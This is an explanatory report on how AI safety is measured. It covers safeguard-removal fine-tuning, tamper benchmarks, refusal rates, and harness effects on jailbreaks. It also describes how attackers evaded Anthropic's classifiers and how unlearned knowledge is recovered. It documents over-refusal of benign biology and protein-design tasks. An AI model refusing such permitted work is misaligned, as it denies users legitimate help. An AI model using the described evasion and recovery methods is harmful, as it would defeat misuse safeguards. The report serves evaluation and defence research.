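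A model may comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer, so a rise in compliance alone doesn't show what the model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measured compliance and knowledge separately in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They removed the safeguards from Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, in one condition by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They tested compliance by asking open-ended questions about biological weapons. They tested knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to such weapons. Models rarely refuse the WMDP questions because they are mostly innocuous in themselves.

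Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests. After the safeguards were removed, compliance rose to as much as 95 percent. Accuracy on the knowledge questions hardly changed, ranging from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest both before and after the removal.

The toolkit multiplies accuracy by compliance to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", and the safety gap is the difference between the estimates before and after removal. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 4 percent of requests before removal and 90 percent afterwards, the estimate would rise from 0.02 to 0.50 for the small model and from 0.03 to 0.77 for the large one. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same general pattern in their real data. Refusals kept the original models' scores low at nearly every size, so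 the gap was wider for more knowledgeable models. The pattern also appeared in a second model family, Qwen-2.5.

The estimate is crude because a model that complied with every request and guessed at random among four options would score 0.25 without any relevant knowledge. Scores on the innocuous questions may also overstate how well a model would answer dangerous ones, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. The change in score from before to after removal is more reliable than the absolute scores.

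This is fairly strong evidence that the knowledge behind the newly compliant answers was in the model throughout. Training on fifty-one examples could hardly have taught a model the answers to a broad biology test, and if it had, accuracy would have risen, but it stayed the same. The original models, with their refusals intact, also answered the multiple-choice questions just as well. Refusal training had pushed the refusal rate close to its limit but had not measurably changed the capability that the rate was supposed to stand for. This evidence concerns only the capability and doesn't show whether any disposition to comply survived.

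### How well defences hold

The models in the Safety Gap study had ordinary safeguards, so the study doesn't show whether better ones would resist tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added special defences. It tested them against nine types of tampering, including harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning and changes to internal activations. An automated grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

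For each model and type of attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests but damage it so badly that it may be of little use. Without the limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 percent.

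Even within the limit, all 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Some already scored high before any tampering, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct at 0.64. Smaller trials with larger models found no evidence that size helps a model resist tampering, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, lowered the worst-case score the most, from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 percent for the undefended one. The grader gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so some of TAR's apparent resistance may reflect a less capable model. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's abilities and reduced the harm from innocent fine-tuning, but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. An earlier summary of *TamperBench*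 named Triplet as a leading defence, but the final abstract does not include that claim.

A defence can also look effective because the attack was weak. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a milder form of fine-tuning, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned brought any model's score below 0.82 at any setting. Someone who had run only the milder test might have concluded that the capability was gone.

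Hossain and colleagues studied safeguards based on refusal. They did not test methods that try to keep a model ignorant of a subject, so their results don't show whether unlearned knowledge comes back.

### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues (2023) saw this after training GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on widely used datasets of harmless instructions, though harmful examples weakened refusals more. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness scores in *TamperBench*.

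Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal. They fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two harmless collections, and compliance with unsafe requests rose substantially in every case. When they instead trained the Meta model on its own answers to the same harmless questions, compliance rose far less. Updating the weights therefore wasn't enough to explain the loss, and the new content or style of the human-written answers seemed to matter more. That would make sense if refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, since training on answers that start in an unfamiliar way could change those tokens.

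The size of the effect is hard to measure precisely because it varies with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, Fraser and colleagues found that the same model, trained on the same data for the same time, could comply with 73 or 82 percent of unsafe requests depending only on the seed.

A more serious objection, from the same Canadian research group, is that a loss of capability can be mistaken for a loss of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and examined some of the answers. Two of the datasets call for very short replies, such as a letter or a yes or no. Models trained on them sometimes answered harmful requests in the same way, for example with a single letter. Llama Guard, the automated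 judge, marked many of these replies as unsafe.

Their results also complicate the claim that harmless fine-tuning reliably makes models less safe. Harmfulness generally rose early in training and then fell. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before training, while the two largest were about as harmful as before. The earlier study found no such recovery, but it used different models and counted compliance rather than harmful content. Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that those two measures can give different results for the same model.

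This objection weakens studies that count lost refusals without checking the answers. It applies much less to the Safety Gap and *TamperBench* results, because both measured what the models could still do. Even there, the Llama-3 models that FAR.AI had fine-tuned lost some ability. A judge typically rated their answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, although their multiple-choice scores had barely changed. The loss was smaller in larger models, and erasing the refusal direction instead of fine-tuning caused almost no loss.

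## What refusal rates and filter block rates measure

To measure a refusal rate, researchers give a model a set of requests, collect one or more answers to each, and have a judge, usually a keyword search or another language model, decide which answers are refusals. Changing any of these steps can change the rate even if the model's weights stay the same. This kind of two-way sorting is common in safety benchmarks. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on sorting results into two classes, such as harmful and harmless.

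### Which requests to send

A set of harmful requests can be so easy to refuse that it doesn't distinguish between models. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, includes four collections that test whether models decline harmful requests. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found average pass rates of 92 to 94 percent on three of them. Only the fourth, HarmBench, still distinguished between the 81 models on the leaderboard, with an average pass rate of 67 percent.

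The researchers then tested whether HarmBench's 398 usable items measure a single tendency to refuse. If they do, one number for each language model, together with the properties of each item, should predict which items the language model passes. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The best statistical model using one number per language model typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72 percent. That rose to about 77 percent when each language model had separate numbers for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. This modest improvement appeared in all five random splits of the data.

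The copyright items, a quarter of the total, stood out most. Stewart and colleagues argue that success on them depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, so a model that never memorised the text can pass without any tendency to refuse. A HarmBench score therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has been trained to refuse. The evidence is limited because many of the 81 models share a developer and language models graded all the answers.

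### Harmless requests and Youden's J

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. Youden's J, a statistic for rating diagnostic tests, corrects for this by also counting refusals of harmless requests:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Youden's J is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. It is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds at the same rate. Suppose model A refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 90 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 80 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones. Model A refuses more requests of both kinds, but its J is 0.05, compared with 0.75 for model B.

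*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found real models that differ in this way. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that ask for the same kind of work on different targets. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism in the dual-use version. Each prompt was given to 19 models five times. J here compares the dual-use and benign versions.

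| Model | Refused overall | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished between the three prompt versions. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J. The overall refusal rate rose by 16 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, mostly because Opus 4.7 refused more benign prompts, which is not a safety improvement. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the rest of the increase came from the third version.

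J depends heavily on which requests count as harmful. The dual-use prompts in *RefusalBench* have a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might help to neutralise it, so refusing isn't clearly right. When Weidener and colleagues replaced the dual-use prompts with 15 plainly harmful requests, the J of Nemotron 3 Super rose from 0.06 to 0.89, while that of GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.38 to 0.06. J also gives the same weight to turning away a student as to giving a weapons maker slightly more help, so a developer worried about catastrophic misuse might reasonably accept a low value. The results show that refusal rates are a poor way to rank models by how well they tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, but not that Grok 4.20 is the safest model.

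Tests of disguised requests are especially misleading when they leave out harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, sending each in plain text and again with letters replaced by look-alike characters. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 percent of the harmful requests and 10 percent of the harmless ones. In disguise, it refused 99 percent of both, so its J (the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless one) fell from 0.82 to zero. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 percent of the disguised harmful requests and 30 percent of the disguised harmless ones, for a J of 0.61. Judged only on the disguised harmful requests, Llama would look slightly safer than Qwen.

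Much of Llama's loss came from the instructions telling it that the disguised text was encoded. Putting the same instructions around ordinary text raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10 to 83 percent. The results also varied with the disguise. When the requests were written in a different alphabet, Llama's J was 0.18, and Mistral-7B refused every harmful request only because it couldn't read the characters, which also made it refuse every harmless one.

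Zhang and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through three stages of published post-training. Its refusal rate on disguised harmful requests went from 99 to 94 percent, a change small enough to be chance. J rose from 0.20 to 0.46 because the model refused fewer harmless requests, an improvement that would not have shown up in the usual measure, the refusal rate on harmful requests.

### Sampling and setting

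A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so the result depends on how researchers combine repeated attempts. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both alone and inside five "harnesses". A harness is software that gives a model instructions, tools and several steps to work in. They ran each single-prompt test three times. For GPT-5.6-Luna and requests rephrased in the past tense, a harness called STELLA lowered the average attack success rate from 26.7 to 22.7 percent, but raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in three attempts from 36 to 40 percent. STELLA therefore appears to make the model safer by the first measure but less safe by the second, which is closer to what a persistent attacker experiences.

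The harness could matter far more than the sampling. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 refused 98.7 percent of the requests when asked directly. With the same weights inside a harness called DrugAgent, it refused 18.7 percent, and the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in three attempts rose from 2 to 72 percent. An attack that adapts to the model's replies succeeded on 2 percent of requests when GPT-5.5 was tested alone, and on 38 to 60 percent inside the five harnesses.

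In a smaller test on 36 of the *RefusalBench* prompts, rewording the standing instructions alone changed the refusal rates of three models from other companies by 27 to 87 percentage points, and those of the two Anthropic models by less than 7. A refusal rate therefore measures how a model behaves in a particular setting, and a developer who reports the rate without the setting leaves out much of what determined it.

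### What the judge counts

Many answers are neither clear refusals nor clear help. Judges in *RefusalBench* sorted answers into five classes. The overall refusal rate was 30.2 percent counting only direct and indirect refusals, 31.5 percent with empty or irrelevant answers added, and 47.3 percent with partly helpful answers added. The paper defines its main measure one way in its methods and another in its results. The choice of definition hardly affected the ranking of models, but it hid a real difference in behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17 percent of the dual-use prompts, yet it answered only 16 percent in full and gave partial help with caveats for most of the rest.

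A judge meant to detect harm may only be detecting the absence of a refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested their judge on harmless requests in plain text, where no jailbreak was possible, and it labelled 61 to 70 percent of the answers successful jailbreaks. On harmful requests, its score was within a percentage point of 100 percent minus the refusal rate. They dropped the measure and reported no attack success rates. Their refusal judge wrongly counted answers that merely repeated the disguised text as refusals. Six of the twelve faults they found in their own methods made models look safer than they were. They suspect that such errors survive because nobody has a reason to look for a bug after finding that no attack worked.

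Many answers in the chemistry study were neither judged harmful nor counted as refusals. When GPT-6-Luna was tested alone with direct requests, three language-model graders judged an average of only 2.7 percent of its answers harmful, and a keyword search found explicit refusals in only 46.0 percent. At least half of the answers therefore fell into neither group. Some may have been refusals in words that the search missed, and others may have been evasive, incomplete or chemically wrong, but the published totals don't separate these cases.

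The difference between refusing and failing to help matters because only a refusal is evidence of a trained disposition. A model that tries to help but gets the chemistry wrong is safe only because it lacks the ability, and a more capable replacement may not be safe. Inside DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna's explicit refusals fell to 8.7 percent, but its attack success rate also fell, to 1.3 percent. GPT-5.2 had also refused less in the same harness, but it gave far more harmful answers. A fall in refusals can therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in harmful answers. Experts did not check whether the answers were correct, so the attack success rates are only estimates of useful help.

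A refusal may also come from the provider's filter, which can stop a request before the model answers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) counted these blocks separately from the model's own refusals. It used 61 routine biology tasks based on published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed danger, often in an attached data file. GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, and the model declined only 4 percent. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, refusals ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the dangerous ones. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones, apparently because the filters reacted to words such as "pathogen" in the request, while the danger in the other tasks was in the data.

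The *RefusalBench* figures for Claude may largely measure a filter too. On the benchmark's 15 plainly harmful requests, every refusal from an Anthropic model was a block by the service, and 99.8 percent of Anthropic's refusals on the main prompts cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat the rates as properties of the whole service, and the rates are little evidence of what training did to the weights.

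### How an output filter works

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the best-documented filters. The company writes a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial examples and trains a classifier on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, which means it stopped about 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

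That version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could exploit this by scattering a request among harmless material or having the model answer in coded language, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. The replacement evaluates the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

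It works in two stages to save money. A linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal activations, scores every exchange. Like the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal, it depends on the model registering internally that something is harmful. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores:

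final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the result is above a threshold, the system stops the answer. The probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, so the first stage adds almost no computation.

Lowering a filter's threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more innocent ones, so a developer can always raise the block rate by accepting more false alarms. To compare filters fairly, the researchers set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

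### Measuring false alarms and missed attacks

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that stops 95 percent of the harmful exchanges and 0.05 percent of the rest will stop 95 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones, so it flags about 0.06 percent of all traffic. If it missed every harmful exchange, that rate would only fall to about 0.05 percent. A low flag rate therefore means that the filter blocks few ordinary users, but it isn't evidence of how well the filter stops attackers.

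Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it intervene, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, 87 percent lower than the 0.38 percent reported for the original system. The paper counts all queries, some of which may have deserved a block, so the true false-alarm rate is probably a little lower. The paper also gives 0.073 percent for its own version of the older design, so most of the drop from 0.38 percent came from something other than the new architecture. An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for a small group such as biologists.

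Anthropic measured missed attacks by paying people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on many questions. The testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design (0.019 per thousand queries). They found one in 198,000 queries against the new system (0.005 per thousand) after roughly 1,700 hours of work.

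One vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the new system were no better than the old, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. That calculation assumes that queries are independent, which they aren't when a tester refines one idea for hours. The result also depends on the testers' skill. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The evidence favours the new system but doesn't establish how much better it is.

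Getting past the filter doesn't always give an attacker the model's full ability. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly when asked normally, but only 32 and 49 percent under two of the methods for evading the older filter. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less. A count of breaches would treat both methods alike, so the researchers also graded how detailed the answers were.

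### Access to a hosted model

A filter hides a capability by design, as in Anthropic's Fable 5, released in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, but the company launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. When the filter fires, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to Opus 5 by about 85 percent in its own tests. This change to the filter let users get answers to far more biology queries from Fable 5.

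The company says that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no block rate. The 85 percent figure measures the improvement for legitimate users, so it can't show whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

Blocks are also hard for outsiders to count. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filter checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger it. A tester who looks only for refusals may record a switch to Opus as an ordinary answer from Fable. One safeguard, which covers the development of advanced language models, was at first invisible to users, but Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off and would make the safeguard visible.

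Block rates are poor evidence about what a model contains, but they can be sound evidence about what users of a hosted service receive. For a company that keeps its weights secure, what users receive may matter most. The company can measure this almost directly by having skilled testers attack the complete service and graders check how useful the resulting answers are, so it has much less need for a proxy.

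Such a measurement still covers only the attacks tried and the kinds of harm graded. Researchers reported in January 2026 that even the harmless-looking outputs of a filtered model can pass on some of its capability. A block rate is no longer informative once the model's weights leave the company's servers.

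## How unlearning works and what its scores leave out

Developers use unlearning to try to delete the knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. However, unlearning is usually another round of fine-tuning, and its training losses can fall a long way while the knowledge stays in the weights. A low score on questions about the targeted subject is therefore not necessarily better evidence of removal than a high refusal rate.

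### What the training rewards

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Ordinary training lowers L, the average of −log p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises L on the forget set instead. Gradient difference also protects the retain set, by minimising

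loss = −L_forget + αL_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the averages on the two sets, and α sets how much the second one counts.

Deleting the knowledge raises L_forget and so lowers the training loss, −L_forget. Anything else that makes the recorded wording improbable also lowers it, such as giving the same answer in other words. The training loss also has no lower bound. Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it by 2.3, and cutting p from 0.0001 to 0.00001 lowers it by the same amount, even though the model was already very unlikely to give the answer. Training can therefore keep damaging the model long after it has stopped answering. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small model that had undergone gradient ascent answered a question about an invented author's parents by repeating the word "always".

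*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method of that name, NPO, to prevent this kind of collapse. It takes DPO, the preference loss used in refusal training, and drops the preferred answer:

loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log N)

The symbols are the same as in DPO, so N is the unwanted answer's current probability divided by its original probability. If β is 1, the loss starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.19 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was originally, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) explains that this loss has a lower bound, which makes training more stable. But the loss depends only on the probability of particular answers, so it rewards a model for not giving them, whether or not the model has forgotten them.

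Another preference-style method trains the model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions in the forget set. This is refusal training, and its loss does not reward deleting the knowledge.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its answers. It minimises

loss = ‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

Here h is the activations at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the same layer's activations in the original model. The text f comes from the forget set and r from the retain set. The vector u is a random direction fixed before training, and the constant c sets how far to push. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance. The first term pushes the activations on forget text towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations on retain text where they were.

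RMU comes closer to rewarding deletion, because the later layers no longer get the information they need. But the loss doesn't require those layers to lose any knowledge, and both terms can be small only if the model can tell forget text from other text. A model could achieve a low loss by learning to recognise a dangerous subject and scramble its processing whenever it comes up. The target doesn't have to represent ignorance either. When *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness, the method still succeeded at unlearning by the usual scores, and the models also did better on a test of truthfulness.

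### WMDP and TOFU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both RMU and the questions on weapons-related subjects that the Safety Gap study used. The 3,668 questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and each has four options. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote them asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous information. By this measure, unlearning succeeds if forget accuracy falls to about 25 percent, the score from guessing, while general ability stays about the same. The usual test of general ability is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

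| Model | Biology, before and after RMU | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The three older methods in the comparison did much worse. On Zephyr-7B, the best of them lowered the biology score only to 43.8 percent and lost 7 points on MMLU. RMU's loss on MMLU was small on average, but its college virology score fell from 52 percent to about 26, close to guessing.

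*The WMDP Benchmark* infers that models with low scores "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use", which treats forget accuracy as a proxy for capability. The paper also warns against relying on WMDP alone.

The other main benchmark, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), tests whether a model can forget invented people. GPT-4 made up 200 authors and wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. The researchers fine-tuned two models on all the authors, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers could also fine-tune a fresh copy on only the remaining authors and know that it had never seen the others. WMDP has no comparable model that never saw the material to be forgotten.

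The comparison between the unlearned model and the control uses a "truth ratio" for each question in the forget set, which is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one, after adjusting for length. A model that retains the answer has a ratio well below 1. A statistical test then compares the distributions of the two models' ratios, and its p-value is the "forget quality". A value near 1 means the test found no difference.

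That may only mean that there were too few questions. There are 40 questions about two authors, and with 40 ratios from each model, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the two cumulative distributions differ by at least about 0.30 at some point (on a scale from 0 to 1). With the 400 questions about 20 authors, a gap of about 0.10 would be enough.

Even so, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the two-author task. Some did on the larger tasks, but they left the models unusable. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported 0.99 on the same two-author task. That score means only that 40 questions did not distinguish the model from the control, so it does not establish near-perfect removal.

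These benchmarks are widely used. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31 percent used TOFU or WMDP. At the end of 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) still called TOFU the de facto testbed, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) described WMDP as a specialised standard for hazardous knowledge.

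### Good scores without forgetting

Thaker and colleagues showed that a filter that changes no weights can get nearly perfect results on TOFU. When a question or answer contains the full name of an author in the forget set, the filter replaces the answer with an apology. It blocked every forget question in the two smaller tasks and 99.7 percent in the largest, and it never blocked a question about a retained author. The filter still fails TOFU's stated aim, because a model never trained on the forget set wouldn't respond with that apology. A researcher who counted only right and wrong answers would have missed this failure.

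Another method, ECO, used a classifier to spot WMDP questions and then corrupted them before they reached the model. The testing software puts a line naming the subject above every question. Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier relied on the word "college", which appeared in that line for the general-knowledge questions but not for the hazardous ones. Without the line, the classifier was right only 37 percent of the time.

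They also put a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author in the same prompt. A properly retrained model should make up an answer to the first and get the second right. The model trained to say "I do not know" refused both, while ECO's model answered both correctly. For WMDP, they replaced one wrong option in ordinary exam questions with "SARS-CoV-2", leaving the correct option in place. The original model generally did slightly better with this change, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance, as one would expect if a hazardous word scrambles its processing.

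Most of these tests show only that unlearning damaged knowledge the model should have kept. Rewording gives better evidence that knowledge it should have lost has survived. Li and colleagues used NPO on a model that had learned that an invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Afterwards, the model still answered "She mainly writes in English", even though the probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap between the model's answer and the original had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20.

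Their explanation is that probabilities must add up to 1, so when training makes one answer less likely, others become more likely. Suppose a model gives the recorded sentence a 60 percent chance, paraphrases of it 30 percent, and everything else 10 percent. If training eliminates only the recorded sentence and the rest keep their proportions, the paraphrases rise to 75 percent. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. It applies to any loss that penalises one wording, and the usual scores don't detect it because they are based on that same wording.

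### Indirect routes to a fact

Facts can also come back by inference, as in the example of the deleted tiger. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 invented people and 48 rules about family relationships. A model might lose the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross, but keep the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. The researchers used four methods to try to remove a single fact along with enough supporting facts that nobody could deduce it. The methods either left a way to deduce the fact or destroyed more than 20 percent of the unrelated facts.

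A model retrained without the sentence about Camila's child could also infer that fact from the supporting facts, so leaving those in place is a failure only under some definitions of removal.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues report the most detailed test of indirect questions in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026). They applied six unlearning methods to three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and asked about each fact directly and through six kinds of reasoning. For example, if a model has unlearned that a man was a French citizen, they might ask on which continent he held citizenship. NPO removed 72 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's original accuracy on direct questions and 61 percent on simple chains like this one. It removed only 31 percent on questions that work by elimination, and 27 percent on questions that reason backwards from a false conclusion.

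This was not true of every method. On the same model, RMU removed only 22 percent of the accuracy on direct questions, but 81 percent on elimination questions. A model may also guess some answers correctly without knowing the fact, since eliminating options leaves fewer to choose from.

Qian and colleagues then tried three ways of recovering answers to questions that the unlearned models now got wrong. In the first, they sampled five answers and counted a success if any was right. In the second, they repeated key words from the question, and in the third, they rounded the weights to 4-bit precision, a common way of making a model smaller. The table gives the range across the three models for direct questions.

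| Unlearning method | Five samples | Repeated key words | Rounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 18–83% | 9–95% | 78–86% |
| NPO | 30–49% | 25–34% | 82–87% |
| RMU | 32–74% | 29–59% | 18–59% |

The five-sample figures are the weakest evidence. A model that had lost a fact but had a 20 percent chance of guessing it would be right at least once in five independent tries about 67 percent of the time. The judge also accepted any response that contained the right answer somewhere, which favours rambling. A control model never trained on the facts would show how much of the recovery was luck, but the published comparison doesn't include one. Recovery was higher for indirect questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons. Qian and colleagues think this shows that unlearning leaves deeper knowledge intact. Recovery could also be higher because broader answers, such as the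 name of a continent, are easier to guess.

Rounding the weights gives much better evidence, even though it changes them, because it adds no information about the forgotten facts and the test allowed only one answer. Gradient ascent and NPO probably move many weights so little that the old and new values round to the same number, which undoes the unlearning. If a developer released such a model, the facts could return when a user compressed it to run on a laptop.

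One method that did not fail, PALU, flattens the model's preferences among its most likely next words. On Llama-3.1-8B, it allowed at most 13 percent recovery under any of the three tests. But it also halved the model's score on a set of reasoning problems, so some of its resistance to recovery may just reflect damage to the model. RMU kept 99 percent of the reasoning score but allowed far more recovery.

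Models that also accept images provide an especially clear case. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, used RMU to try to make Qwen3-VL-8B forget real people, landmarks, cars and fruits. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a picture fell from 89 to 2.5 percent, but when the question gave the name instead of the picture, accuracy fell only from 86 to 84 percent. The model still had the knowledge but could no longer connect the picture to it.

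### What a probe can show

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside a model without relying on its answers, by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes a probe trained on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested on the other half. At every layer of the RMU models, the probe predicted the right option only slightly more often than guessing would.

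*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note from 2024, found that one of these models, Zephyr-7B, still had most of the biology knowledge it seemed to have lost. The note compared the model's activations before and after RMU to find the random direction that the training had added, then stopped the model from using it. This restored about 71 percent of the lost accuracy in biology and 45 percent in cybersecurity. Based on the scores in the earlier table, that would bring its accuracy to roughly 54 percent in biology and 35 percent in cybersecurity.

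One direction for each subject can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the knowledge must have been in the model. The probes probably failed because the added noise masked the signal they were meant to detect. The note reports a few days of informal work on one model, and its method did not recover all the knowledge. It calls the rest "deep" unlearning, but a stronger test might have recovered more.

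A failed probe therefore shows only that one kind of classifier could not find the information in the activations it examined. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model can use it to answer questions. The probe may also have learned part of the task from its own training examples. Running the same probe on an untrained model would show how much it learned this way.

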